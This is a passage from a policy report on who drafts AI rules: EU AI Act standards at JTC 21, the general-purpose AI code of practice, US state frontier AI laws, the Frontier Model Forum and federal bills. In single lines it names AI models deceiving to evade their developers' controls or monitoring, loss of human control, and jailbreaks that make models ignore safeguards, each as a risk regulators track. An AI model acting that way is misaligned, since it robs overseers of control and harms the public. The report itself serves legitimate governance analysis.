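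ANEC and BEUC have argued that standards should not interpret fundamental rights at all. The checklist already partly follows this approach, but it leaves open who should interpret those rights instead. If neither the Commission nor the courts do so, keeping companies from defining rights in a committee could leave each company to define them for itself.

### What happened to the unions' and consumers' comments

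There is much less evidence on public-interest delegates, mainly because JTC 21's drafts and comments are confidential. Outsiders can see when a comment was submitted and what stage the draft reached afterwards, but they can't compare the wording of comments and drafts as researchers did for ISO 26000.

ETUC's attempt is the best documented. In June 2025 the committee put its drafts on quality management and risk management to an internal ballot. ETUC's specialists met on 13 June, agreed on joint comments and sent them to Working Group 2, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The group received many other comments and held meetings to resolve them.

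On 14 October the group agreed unanimously on a draft text on quality management, which went out to public enquiry. Unanimity is a good sign, but it does not show whether the unions got the changes they asked for. They may have accepted a text they found tolerable and saved their remaining objections for the enquiry, when national bodies would vote.

The risk management draft took longer. Before the June ballot, civil society groups had a chance to influence it at an invitation-only online workshop on 22 April, where the editors presented the draft and participants gave their views. After the ballot, some experts asked the group to reconsider its decisions on their comments. By November the group had dealt with the requests about definitions and general requirements, and was working through those on the risk management process. This stage was important because the committee would have to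 settle the meaning of risk in the definitions, but ETUC does not identify who made which requests.

On 3 October 2025, ANEC presented a checklist to help consumer experts judge whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights, with financial services as a case study. The working group agreed on the quality management text 11 days later, so the checklist probably came too late to affect that draft in committee. National consumer associations could still use it during the enquiry, and it came early enough for the drafts on data and bias.

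ANEC was also preparing people for the national committees, which cast the votes. A charitable fund paid for a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries, who began training in early 2025 to join their national committees and help draft comments. This was a sensible use of a small sum, since those committees have so few consumer delegates. But nine is still not many, and a newcomer would have had only a few months before the first drafts went to a vote.

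Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving how the standards protected rights. They may well be right, particularly in working groups where a persistent expert can change a clause, but there is no published draft or comment log to confirm their accounts. Dornier was more cautious about the effect of the higher participation, saying "We will see once the voting has passed."

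### The Inclusiveness task group

SBS and ETUC proposed the Inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter* explains that the Commission's formal request in May 2023 required CEN and CENELEC to ensure appropriate representation and effective participation. The two bodies must report on this to the Commission every six months. Someone from ETUC has chaired the group from the start, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active members include the Commission and a few industry representatives.

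Its newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers, is the main public source on what the committee is doing. It lists meetings, ballots and the stage of each draft, so a small organisation can find out when to act without attending everything, but it doesn't report who argued for what. After the questionnaire, the group also proposed several measures to make the committee more inclusive, but these are on the same closed platform as the results, so the people they are meant to bring in cannot read them.

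### The measures to speed up drafting

In autumn 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees their committees, tried to make up for lost time. On 30 September it postponed new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. In mid-October it went further with two exceptional measures, which ETUC describes:

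- If the vote at the public enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard without a second, formal vote.
- Small drafting groups of "already active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.

Dropping the formal vote removes a safeguard, because national bodies ordinarily see how the committee handled the enquiry comments before they vote on the final text. Under the new measure, a country that voted yes expecting the committee to fix a clause could not change its vote if the committee did not. The Annex III organisations also lose their second chance to submit a formal opinion. They can still try to defeat a draft at the enquiry, as opponents of ISO 45001 did with an earlier draft in 2016, but they have to persuade the national bodies by then.

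The drafting groups could matter more, because they involve fewer people at the stage when a clause is easiest to change. The "already active" criterion favours people whose employers have paid for years of meetings, even though it sounds neutral. ANEC and ETUC have experts who should qualify, but the consumer professionals ANEC was training probably would not, nor would a civil society group that had only just got access to the documents.

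Some working group members objected, and the chair took their concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures. There is no public list of who sat in the drafting groups, so the effect on participation can only be inferred. Faster work suits organisations that depend on grants. The pause on new projects helps them by giving them fewer documents to follow, but it could delay work on subjects outside the request, such as guidance on ethics.

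Commission officials stressed how urgent the long-overdue standards were, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. But the Commission was also requiring the committee to show that everyone could take part effectively, and the October measures make that harder.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

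The answer on affiliations is consistent with what the Commission later told the Ombudsman, that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The answer on minutes is harder to accept. The Commission had explained in its January letter that the committee uploads its minutes to the platform after each meeting, and five officials in the AI Office unit that follows JTC 21 can open the committee's folders there. The Commission did not treat the minutes as documents in its possession, even though these officials could apparently read them.

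By then the group had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested borrowing from the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In a letter with 13 questions, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she raised the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. That statement was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of those bodies' work.

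The European Commission partly conceded this point in its reply of 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the drafting closely and check the results, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It said its own staff would assess the AI standards. For earlier standards it had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21.

The Commission conceded much less on secrecy. It argued that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, because a standard has legal effects only after it is cited in the Official Journal. The 2024 judgment on access to the toy standards therefore did not apply to them, it said, and publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that anyone who wanted a say could comment during the public enquiry.

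This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it gives the public access mostly after the committee has made the important choices. An enquiry draft shows what the committee decided, but not which alternatives it rejected or who opposed them. The commercial argument is also weaker for some documents. Standards bodies sell standards, so a leaked draft might cost them sales, but publishing a list of the experts' employers probably would not.

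The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude every company that sells AI, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a good argument against adopting all the rules, but not against disclosure, because CEN could publish that an expert works for Microsoft and still let the expert keep the seat. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how the disclosure suggestion would affect the standards bodies' business model.

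The secrecy rules are narrower than some participants believe. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies the ban to information that someone received in the work but that does not appear in the official minutes, and makes an exception for consent. It resembles the common rule that people may repeat what they heard at a meeting without naming the speaker. One non-profit participant nevertheless thought the rules barred discussing who was on the committee. Under a separate rule, working documents should stay within the participating bodies.

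In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), a letter dated 30 April, Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but said that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had never decided whether the public interest in disclosure might extend to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

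On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman decided that there had been no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later she put that request in the headline of a press release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

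The finding that the Commission did not break its duties does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions but not private bodies such as CEN, and cannot force either to follow a suggestion. A court could order the Commission to release documents, but an applicant must first ask the Commission to reconsider its refusal. Corporate Europe Observatory did not do so after the Commission's answer in August 2025, so its request could not lead to a ruling on whether the public may see who writes the standards.

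## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk AI systems, but the AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power products such as ChatGPT. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a code of practice for these models. They finished it in July 2025, after nine months of comments from companies, campaigners, academics and governments.

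The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every company that provides a general-purpose model. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

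Companies must obey the act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), companies that sign can show that they comply with the act by following the code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. The code seems to protect signatories less than a harmonised standard would. The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and it does not mention a presumption of conformity.

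### Why the Commission used independent chairs

The EU probably used a code rather than a standard mainly because time was short. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and called for a code by 2 May 2025, three months before companies' duties for general-purpose models began. A standards committee usually needs years, so it was unlikely to meet that date. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards. The third draft of the code says that it may serve as a "bridge" until a harmonised standard exists.

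The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

These chairs had much more power than the chair of a standards committee because they read the comments and decided what to write, without needing consensus or a vote. A company could not hold up a clause by objecting repeatedly, the way advertisers did in the Do Not Track talks, but public-interest groups also could not block one the way environmental groups did when they persuaded national committees to reject the candle test. Once the chairs had finished, the Commission, the member states and the companies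 made the remaining decisions, and companies could refuse to sign.

### How the drafting worked

One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the safety chapter, covering how companies assess systemic risks, reduce them by technical means and manage them internally. After each draft, participants answered a written survey and discussed the text in meetings, and then the chairs revised it. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The dates of the drafts come from Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the numbers of submissions come from the third draft.

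| Stage | Date | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Due by 30 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – |

The Commission says that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that over 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. By either count, the group was much larger than JTC 21, and civil society organisations could take part without a travel budget or a nomination from a national standards body.

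Attending a meeting often gave participants very little chance to contribute. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

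Deadlines were short, and some participants had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Organisations with only one or two people following the whole process found this especially hard. The chairs then wrote the final version in private and delivered it more than two months after the legal deadline.

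The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. They had three weeks to assess it, and sending it back would have left companies without agreed guidance.

### Which risks companies must assess

Much of the argument was about discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. The second draft separated systemic risks, which companies had to identify and reduce, from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. It listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In papers to EU governments that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for it to be moved to the weaker category. The third draft made the change. Companies would then have to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's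 most advanced capabilities.

In an open letter, civil society groups objected that measures against rights abuses, privacy violations and child sexual abuse material would be voluntary. They also complained that the draft shifted responsibility for assessing such risks to the businesses that build products on the models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the companies would decide what was foreseeable.

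The chairs, several of them scientists, saw a narrower purpose for the safety chapter. They explained in July 2025 that the act's definition of systemic risk mainly covers dangers specific to the most advanced models, and they urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to those dangers.

The final text requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
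- Loss of human control over a model
- Help with large-scale cyberattacks
- Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They have to draw on the chapter's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. They then keep only the systemic risks, meaning those that are specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through other products.

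Suppose a model consistently ranks job applicants from one ethnic group too low, and hundreds of recruitment firms build it into their software. The harm could be widespread, but the model's developer could argue that weaker models have the same fault, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It would then have no duty under the chapter to reduce the risk. If the developer did accept the risk as systemic, it could choose its own criteria for how much was acceptable, whereas for the four named risks it has to define measurable levels based on what the model can do.

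Civil society therefore got discrimination back into the compulsory part of the process, but only at the first step. From its point of view, the final code was a little better than the third draft but worse than the second. This matters less for job applicants if the high-risk rules work, because recruitment firms have their own duties on bias under those rules. However, JTC 21 has not yet finished the standards for those duties.

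### When companies need outside evaluators

Someone at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted rules on outside evaluation, though much less fiercely than rules on copyright. Google, Microsoft and Meta argued more generally that the code went beyond the act. More than 350 researchers and others had already signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith.

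The final text requires qualified outsiders to evaluate a model for systemic risks before its release, in addition to the company's own tests. These evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control. They should have enough computing power and time, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's internal workings and to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because safeguards can hide what a model can do.

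The first of two exceptions is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. To use it, the company compares the two on benchmark tests and checks that no known difference would materially increase the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model may well qualify, but a much more capable one should not. The earlier model can be one released before the code existed, which never had to go through the full assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company itself judges whether these conditions are met.

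The second exception applies if a company looks for evaluators early but cannot appoint any, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 working days. It can then release the model without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company that is strict enough about who qualifies as an evaluator might use this exception more often than the chairs intended.

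The code's rules on testing after release give researchers much of what the 2024 letter asked for. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. The letter was not a submission on the code, so it is hard to say how much it influenced the chairs.

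Independent evaluators are chosen for their expertise, not to represent the public. The chapter suggests a doctorate or three years' relevant work as evidence of expertise, which suits a biosecurity specialist but would exclude most people from unions or consumer groups. Someone who can measure how much a model helps with making a pathogen has no special authority to say how much of that risk the public should accept. The company still decides which risks are acceptable. The chapter includes community consultations, surveys of ordinary people and regular talks with affected groups among its examples of how to gather information, but does not require any of them.

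### What companies must publish

Writers made the strongest demands for publication. The European Writers' Council wanted companies to list every copyrighted work they had used for training, because authors cannot complain about a use they don't know about. Companies said the proposed copyright checks would reverse the burden of proof. The final code only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

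Under the safety chapter, a company writes two kinds of document. A framework explains how the company manages systemic risks in general, and a report on each model describes that model's assessment and safeguards. The company sends the AI Office the full framework within five working days of giving it final approval, and each model report before the model goes on the market.

The public gets summaries, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that full publication with only dangerous details removed would have been better, but calls the summaries a significant improvement because several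 companies had published no safety framework at all.

That assessment is fair, although outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a summary leaves out something important. Independent evaluators' findings may be more useful, because the company does not write them and can delay them only briefly. Without them, outsiders depend on the AI Office to compare the summary with the full report. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, which might have let people compare companies, and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

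### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. They accused the AI Office of giving the companies it would regulate much better access to the chairs than it gave anyone else. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. This implies a little over 30 providers, or about one in twelve of the approved organisations.

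The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes, but sources told the investigators that it did not. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to van der Geest, the organisers were saying that only minor changes were possible.

The investigation also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office had ties to model providers. Wavestone, which led the group, had won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. Accenture, whose partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies as paying members. Sources said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not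 automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

The Commission and the AI Office had not replied when the report came out. Wavestone refused to describe its work, and the other two consultants did not respond. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took their complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had still not responded to their criticism.

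The chairs do not seem to have answered the charge directly. In the third draft, a month before the investigation appeared, they had openly listed the provider workshops as part of the process and said they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. In July they wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced legal constraints. Other participants did heavily outnumber model developers in the membership, as Google had complained to the Commission in January, but the charge was about who got to speak to the chairs.

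Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, was more sympathetic, saying that the AI Office could be seen as having struck a compromise, since the act did not require it to include civil society at all. The chairs also had a practical reason to meet providers separately: only those companies know how they test their models and what a new requirement would cost. None of this explains why the other participants could not see the minutes or why civil society had to wait so long for its own meeting.

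The evidence of unequal access is therefore strong, but it is harder to show that the access changed the text. The third draft moved discrimination to the weaker category after Google and Microsoft had asked for that change, which suggests that their access may have mattered. But both companies had also lobbied national governments, and the American government was pressing the Commission to weaken the code. The chairs' reading of the act could also have led them to the same result. There seems to be no public log matching comments to changes, like the one for ISO 26000.

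Companies also had influence outside the workshops, because a voluntary code would have had little effect if no major company signed it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google expressed doubts about taking part. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Public-interest groups could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about AI-generated propaganda, walked out, but others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

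### Who signed and who enforces the code

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The concessions in the third draft may have helped persuade Google to sign, but they did not persuade Meta. Meta still has to meet the act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so.

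The AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models, order a recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft procedure for fines would give the office up to ten years to act, because each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limit. Under the draft, companies could see the case file only through outside advisers.

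The chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. In July 2025 they supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people and recruiting technical experts more quickly and at higher pay. They also wanted a protected channel for whistleblowers, which would help the office learn about problems that companies leave out of their reports.

The AI Office also interprets the code, and many of the provisions need interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. Companies will probably treat such a checklist as the safest way to comply, so whoever writes these studies can affect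 what the code requires in practice.

The AI Office and the AI Board are responsible for reviewing the code. The chairs recommended updating it about every two years with input from independent experts and other stakeholders, though not necessarily in as much depth as the first time. The act also provides for a scientific panel and an advisory forum that includes civil society, but both only advise. The third draft added that an update would apply only to signatories who signed it. Companies could therefore decline a stricter version, but civil society has no similar power over changes that weaken the code.

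### The missing energy data

A dispute over energy reporting tested whether anyone could correct the code after its publication. The AI Act requires companies to keep up-to-date information on how much energy a general-purpose model consumes, including during its development. The code's documentation form also asks for this information, but exempts companies that lack the data. According to *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, called for the Commission to fix this when it assessed the code.

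The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. This is a weakness of the method. When a harmonised standard contains a bad clause, the Commission can restrict that clause's legal effect and keep the rest. With the code, by its own account, it had to accept the energy exception or reject the work of 13 experts on everything else.

Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025, arguing that the exception broke the act and made its energy rules unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who was already investigating JTC 21, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code and how it would decide whether to give the code general validity across the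 EU through a formal legal act, as Lagodinsky had suggested (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026).

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to meet the act's aims, but she has no power to change the code. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission has separately consulted on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI, as part of a study that may lead to a label for AI products. An agreed method would make it harder for companies to say they have no figures. Even then, the code would only encourage companies to publish the figures, though it would require them to give the figures to the AI Office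 on request.

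## Frontier AI rules in the United States and in company forums

State law in the US lets companies that build frontier AI write their own safety rules, but requires them to publish the rules and follow them. No independent chairs draft the rules, as happened with the EU code, and no committee votes on them. Outsiders can influence the rules mainly through the bodies that companies turn to for methods: an association the companies run themselves, a small federal agency and an international standards committee.

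### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains such a model must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

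New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to match California's law closely. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the incidents both states cover include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

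Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must meet. While both laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators had put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standard or require a company to adopt one, and following a standard brings no presumption of conformity. But the clause gives some weight to whatever the industry agrees on. A company may have to explain why it doesn't use a common testing method, and it can defend a weak method as accepted practice if the rest of the industry uses it too.

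The public has little say in these rules or forums. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, considering input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. That list does not include consumers or workers, although the department could presumably hear from them too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

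The most likely source of an industry consensus is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute. The first condition excludes every union and consumer group.

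The Forum's board has one member from each of those six companies, and at least four of the six members work on policy or public affairs. The founders also promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, but it would only have given advice.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum work together on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of their models and the content of safety frameworks. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the next month it began a series of technical reports on safety frameworks. It also gives grants to researchers through its AI Safety Fund.

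Outsiders can sometimes comment on this work. The Frontier Model Forum is accepting comments by email until 21 December 2026 on its framework for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and use the ones it considers relevant. It has not promised to record a decision on each comment or put the result to a vote. Even the ISO committees that answered INTERNORM's comments with a single word had to record a decision on each one, and national bodies then voted on the result.

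A closed group has advantages for some of this work. Companies are more likely to tell each other about an unfixed security flaw when no outsiders are present, and a consumer delegate would have little to add. The case for including outsiders is stronger when the Forum advises on safety frameworks, because a company also uses its framework to state how much risk it will accept on other people's behalf.

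### CAISI and the security agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it industry's main government contact for testing AI. Its guidance is voluntary.

CAISI and NIST publish some draft guidance for comment, and anyone can respond. In 2024 NIST also set up a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Technology companies got most of the attention, but members also included universities, non-profits and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Developers have a closer relationship with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 that let it test their models before and after release, so they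 can discuss results with it that nobody else has seen.

In 2026 much of the government's work on frontier AI became less accessible to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that an executive order set up a classified government assessment of frontier models. One of the federation's projects proposes adding independent assessment and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House presented its Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, in October. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

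Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may be dangerous. This danger is a much weaker reason for not disclosing who may act as an auditor or what result would stop a release.

### What fifty standards experts said

More countries can join the international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, than companies can join the Forum. The committee has 45 participating national members and 25 observers. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, calls consumer engagement a priority but directs consumers to their national standards bodies. An American consumer group therefore has to join the US mirror committee and persuade its other members, many of whom work for technology companies.

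*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a University of Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, examines whether such committees suit frontier AI at all. The researchers interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They chose people with different roles, including committee members, people from competing industry consortia, and people from companies and governments that use standards, because those who write standards have an interest in their institution writing more of them. They asked what standards existed, whether these applied to advanced AI, and who should fill the gaps.

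The interviewees thought well of the established bodies' procedures and reputation, but said companies had adopted few international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act, was an exception.

Interviewees named three groups that lacked the time and money to take part properly: civil society, small and medium-sized firms, and people from poorer countries. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts "struggle to put five hours a week in". Those figures are one person's impression of the extremes, not measured averages. Several interviewees also described companies placing experts on multiple national committees, as Corporate Europe Observatory's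 sources did for JTC 21.

However, interviewees said that OpenAI and several other frontier developers were largely absent from standards work because they had no tradition of it and little reason to learn. Unlike a phone, which has to follow common standards to connect to a network, a language model works without a safety standard. These companies prefer faster institutions such as the Forum, whose reports Roberts and Ziosi count among the documents that often function like standards. So a consumer group that spent 18 months learning ISO procedure might find that the company it most wanted to influence does not take part.

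ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, and some interviewees said that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work further. People who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. This is another reason to pay a few delegates to attend consistently.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should write high-level rules on well-understood problems, while industry consortia and government AI institutes supply the detailed tests, which need frequent updating. This division makes sense technically, but it could exclude public-interest delegates from deciding what counts as passing a test, even if they help decide which risks companies must test for.

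The researchers recommend better training and small, continuing grants for academics and people from poorer countries. They also want standards bodies to make more use of NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST develops with a wide range of contributors before a standards committee takes over. Some civil society interviewees doubted that zero drafts would give them real influence unless they could also participate fully in the committee.

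Roberts and Ziosi studied bias in large language models, and they do not present it as representative of other risks. Fairness is especially difficult for an international committee because countries disagree about it and their laws differ. One interviewee said that a system following an American rule of thumb for fair selection rates would be illegal to use in Britain. People probably agree more widely that a model should not help someone make a biological weapon, although they may still disagree about how much of that risk to accept. The findings on money, time and procedure seem more likely to apply elsewhere, since they match what happened in older committees. The interviews do not show how common each opinion was and cannot establish whether anyone's participation changed a standard.

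### The federal bills

Congress is considering giving some of this work legal force. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal so far for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

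The two representatives turned the frontier AI part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. That version would still have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

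| Proposal | Safety requirements | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR | Models must qualify for a licence | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI | Government sets safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a release |

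Hashim and colleagues do not describe a seat for consumers or workers in any of the three proposals. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the public its clearest formal role by requiring the regulator to follow the normal federal rulemaking procedure. The regulator would generally have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. People harmed by the final rule could challenge it in court. The other two proposals would probably involve the same procedure wherever the regulator had to write binding rules.

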